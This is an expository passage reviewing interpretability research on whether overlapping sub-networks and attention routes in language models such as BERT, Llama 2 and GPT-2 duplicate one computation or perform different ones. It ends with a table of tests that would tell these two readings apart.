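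*The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel et al., 2025) describes a specialised arithmetic route that detects whether the next digit to the right will produce a carry. Looking one digit ahead is usually enough to add two numbers, but not for 147 + 255, where the tens digits add up to 9 and produce a carry only if the units do. With four numbers, the units can carry up to 3, so any tens total ending in 7, 8 or 9 is ambiguous. All the models studied, regardless of size, had trouble adding several numbers for this reason. A complete second route without the same limit should have prevented these errors.

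### Several sources for the same answer

Some parallel routes look more like real alternatives. In *How to think step-by-step*, Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied Llama 2 7B, a 2023 language model, using puzzles about invented creatures. For example, the model might be told that tumpuses are bright, lempuses are tumpuses and Max is a lempus, then asked whether Max is bright. Given six worked examples, the model wrote out its reasoning, which the researchers divided into ten steps.

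At each step, several attention heads wrote the correct next word into the residual stream, all of them in the second half of the model. The researchers then traced where these heads got the word. To complete "Max is a" with "tumpus", for instance, the model could take the word from the question or from a sentence it had just written. The steps that drew a conclusion used both sources. Early steps relied on the question because the model had not yet written the answer.

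Some heads even took the word from the worked examples, where the same creature had a different role. Such a route gives the right word for the wrong reason and would presumably fail on another puzzle. Dutta and colleagues conclude that the routes implement different algorithms. But reading from different places isn't enough to show this, because two heads could copy a word from two places by the same method.

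They also found that about 400 of the model's 1,024 heads were enough to keep over 90% of its original accuracy. Many heads were therefore unnecessary for this task, but the 400 included several routes. To avoid triggering self-repair, the researchers looked for the routes without switching any of them off, so they didn't test whether one could work alone. An easy test would be to change "tumpuses" to another creature in the model's own text but not in the question. If the two sources then supported different answers, removing one group of heads at a time would show what each contributes.

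### Sub-networks that agree until the questions get hard

Sub-networks that seem interchangeable can have different abilities. In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) trained BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They then searched for half of its components to remove, repeating the search with 12 random seeds. Each search could remove attention heads or feed-forward parts, but all of them removed only heads.

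All 12 sub-networks scored within 3 percentage points of the full model on ordinary sentence pairs. The researchers then tried pairs that share many words but where the second sentence doesn't follow, such as "The doctor advised the president" and "The president advised the doctor." Two of the sub-networks had nearly opposite strengths:

| Sub-network | Subject and object swapped | Statement after "if" |
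|---|---|---|
| No. 5 | 19.5% | 50.2% |
| No. 8 | 41.4% | 18.0% |

An example of the second kind is "If the artist slept, the actor ran", which doesn't imply that the actor ran. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 4.1% to 50.2% across the 12 sub-networks.

The sub-networks had too much in common to be separate solutions that competed during training. Nine attention heads appeared in every one, including 12 more sub-networks that Bhaskar and colleagues found by removing 70% of the components. Random selection would almost never produce even one head common to all of them. Four of the nine attend to words that occur in both sentences, which supports a crude rule that sentences with the same words mean the same thing. The sparser sub-networks followed this rule closely. They still got 74–76% of ordinary pairs right but failed on nearly all the difficult ones.

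The full model needs several of these nine heads to do well on difficult pairs. Removing one head lowered accuracy on swapped sentences from 86.7% to 45.4%, and removing three lowered it to 3.6%. Accuracy on ordinary pairs fell by less than 3 points in both cases. The model seems to learn the crude rule first and then add heads that use the same information about repeated words to make finer distinctions. Consistent with this, the number of components needed for the difficult pairs rose during training as the model got better at them.

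Bhaskar and colleagues add that removing the three heads together did more damage than the sum of their separate effects. Their results show this for only two of the four kinds of difficult sentence they report, and by a small margin; for the other two, the combined damage was smaller than the sum. In any case, extra damage from joint removal would suggest that the heads partly substitute for one another, as in an OR gate. The better evidence for a shared core is that the model needs these heads to solve the difficult cases, but the heads can't solve them on their own.

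Similar patterns appeared in RoBERTa and GPT-2, but models with 7 billion parameters or more might behave differently. The main lesson for the pathways hypothesis is that tests need to include difficult sentences, because on ordinary ones these sub-networks look like spare copies of one another even though they aren't.

### Attention spread across heads

If a model packs several computations into the same heads, a single head may be the wrong unit for finding routes. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, looked for signs of this in an 18-layer transformer. They trained a replacement for one attention layer, built from 100,000 features that could each combine several heads. When they restricted each feature to one head, the replacement typically needed two to four times as many active features to be equally accurate.

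They also looked for information spread across layers by training sparse autoencoders, which describe a vector using a few active features, on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10. One autoencoder for both layers needed about half as many active features as two separate ones.

The second result could come from duplication as easily as from packing. If every feature in layer 4 had a duplicate in layer 10, one shared feature could replace each pair, halving the number of features. The duplicates need not be separate routes, because both layers could read the same information from the residual stream. Jermyn and colleagues describe their findings as preliminary.

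*Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, looks more directly at whether heads duplicate each other's work. In it, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split each weight matrix of a small language model into a sum of simple pieces:

$$W\approx\sum_c u_c v_c^{T}$$

Each piece responds to one direction in its input, $v_c$, and writes one direction to its output, $u_c$. A piece can affect several heads at once. The method looks for a set of pieces where only a few matter at each position and the others can be removed in any combination.

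One pair of pieces, active on nearly every token, made several heads attend to recent tokens. Removing one piece sharply reduced this attention in all of those heads, so they shared an attention rule. But when the researchers compared what these heads read and wrote, they found mostly about as much overlap as they would expect from random matrices. They describe the redundancy as "very limited, but nonzero". Several heads can thus connect the same two positions and still carry different information. However, the researchers compared only weights, and they call the evidence weak. Removing the heads' outputs one at a time would directly test whether the heads do different jobs.

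### How few parts does one input need?

The same model had four layers and 67 million parameters. An average position needed 205 of the model's roughly 10,000 working pieces, or 2.1%. This fits one requirement of superposition, that only a few computations run at once.

The low percentage isn't evidence of heavy packing, however, because the model's 24 matrices average about 415 working pieces each, and each matrix has room for 768 that don't interfere with one another. It also doesn't rule out spare copies, because the method, like sparse post-training, would keep only one of two interchangeable pieces.

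The other 98% of the pieces also matter. Running the model with only the necessary pieces raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. An optimiser that chose which supposedly unnecessary pieces to weaken could also make the predictions very poor if it ran for long enough.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI avoided the problem of taking a dense model apart by training models that were sparse from the start. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models trained on Python code with most of their weights set to zero. In the sparsest, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. On 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right quotation mark, the sparse models' circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in a dense model with the same overall loss.

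The quotation-mark circuit has 9 connections. Two neurons detect the opening mark and its type, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string. The circuit's four central components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so most of their connections lie outside the circuit. Those outside connections might serve other tasks, in which case overlapping sub-networks would share components but do different jobs.

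Gao and colleagues' circuits kept working when the researchers fixed every other component at its average value, and the full model did much worse when they removed only the circuit. This is good evidence against a complete backup in these sparse models. Dense models could still have backups, because the sparse models have so few weights that there is little room for spare copies. At a fixed total size, sparser models predict text less well, and they are very expensive to train. The researchers haven't yet found a way to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits easy to understand.

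Another of their circuits determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. A head in this circuit averages a signal from the opening brackets over the whole text, so a long list should dilute the average and make the model treat a nested list as flat. The full model did make this mistake on long lists, so no other route corrected it.

### Telling the two readings apart

The two readings make different predictions:

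| Test | Spare copies of one computation | Different computations in shared parts |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the parts that only one route uses | The model can still do the task | The model loses an ability or part of an answer |
| Remove a part that several routes share | One task suffers | Several tasks suffer |
| Compare the routes' errors | Both find the same kinds of input difficult | Each fails on different kinds of input |
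| Find an input on which one route fails | Another route often supplies the answer | The model fails too, or gets part of the answer wrong |

Researchers have tested the first prediction most often, and the results mostly suggest that overlapping sub-networks perform different computations. Changing the last-digit route changed only the last digit, and removing the circuits from the weight-sparse models did serious damage. The word-copying circuits described earlier gave a similar result. The main exceptions involve self-repair, such as the backup name movers in GPT-2, which offset part of the damage.

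Researchers have studied the second prediction less, because after removing a circuit they usually test the model only on the task they used to find that circuit. The closest thing to a test is the finding that BERT's shared heads matter for several kinds of difficult sentence, but these all belong to one broader task.

The best evidence on errors also comes from BERT, whose sub-networks had different weaknesses. But the search created those sub-networks by removing heads, and the full model may never use them separately. The GPT-2 circuits that Mahale compared also made largely unrelated mistakes, but those circuits may be incomplete samples of one computation. Nobody appears to have measured how correlated errors are between routes made of attention connections.

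The failures on long lists and multi-number sums match the fourth prediction of the view that the sub-networks do different computations. But this evidence is subject to a selection effect, because the researchers would have seen no failure to explain if a second route had let the model answer correctly. A fairer test would be to predict from one route alone which inputs should cause errors, then count how often the full model still gets them right.

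Overlapping sub-networks can do the same job in one part of a model and different jobs in another. In GPT-2's circuit for the Mary and John sentences, most groups of heads have different functions, but several heads can do the final step of copying the name. In Llama 2, several heads in the later layers also write the same answer. Duplication may therefore be more common where a model writes an answer than where it works one out, although two tasks in two older models are weak evidence for a general pattern.
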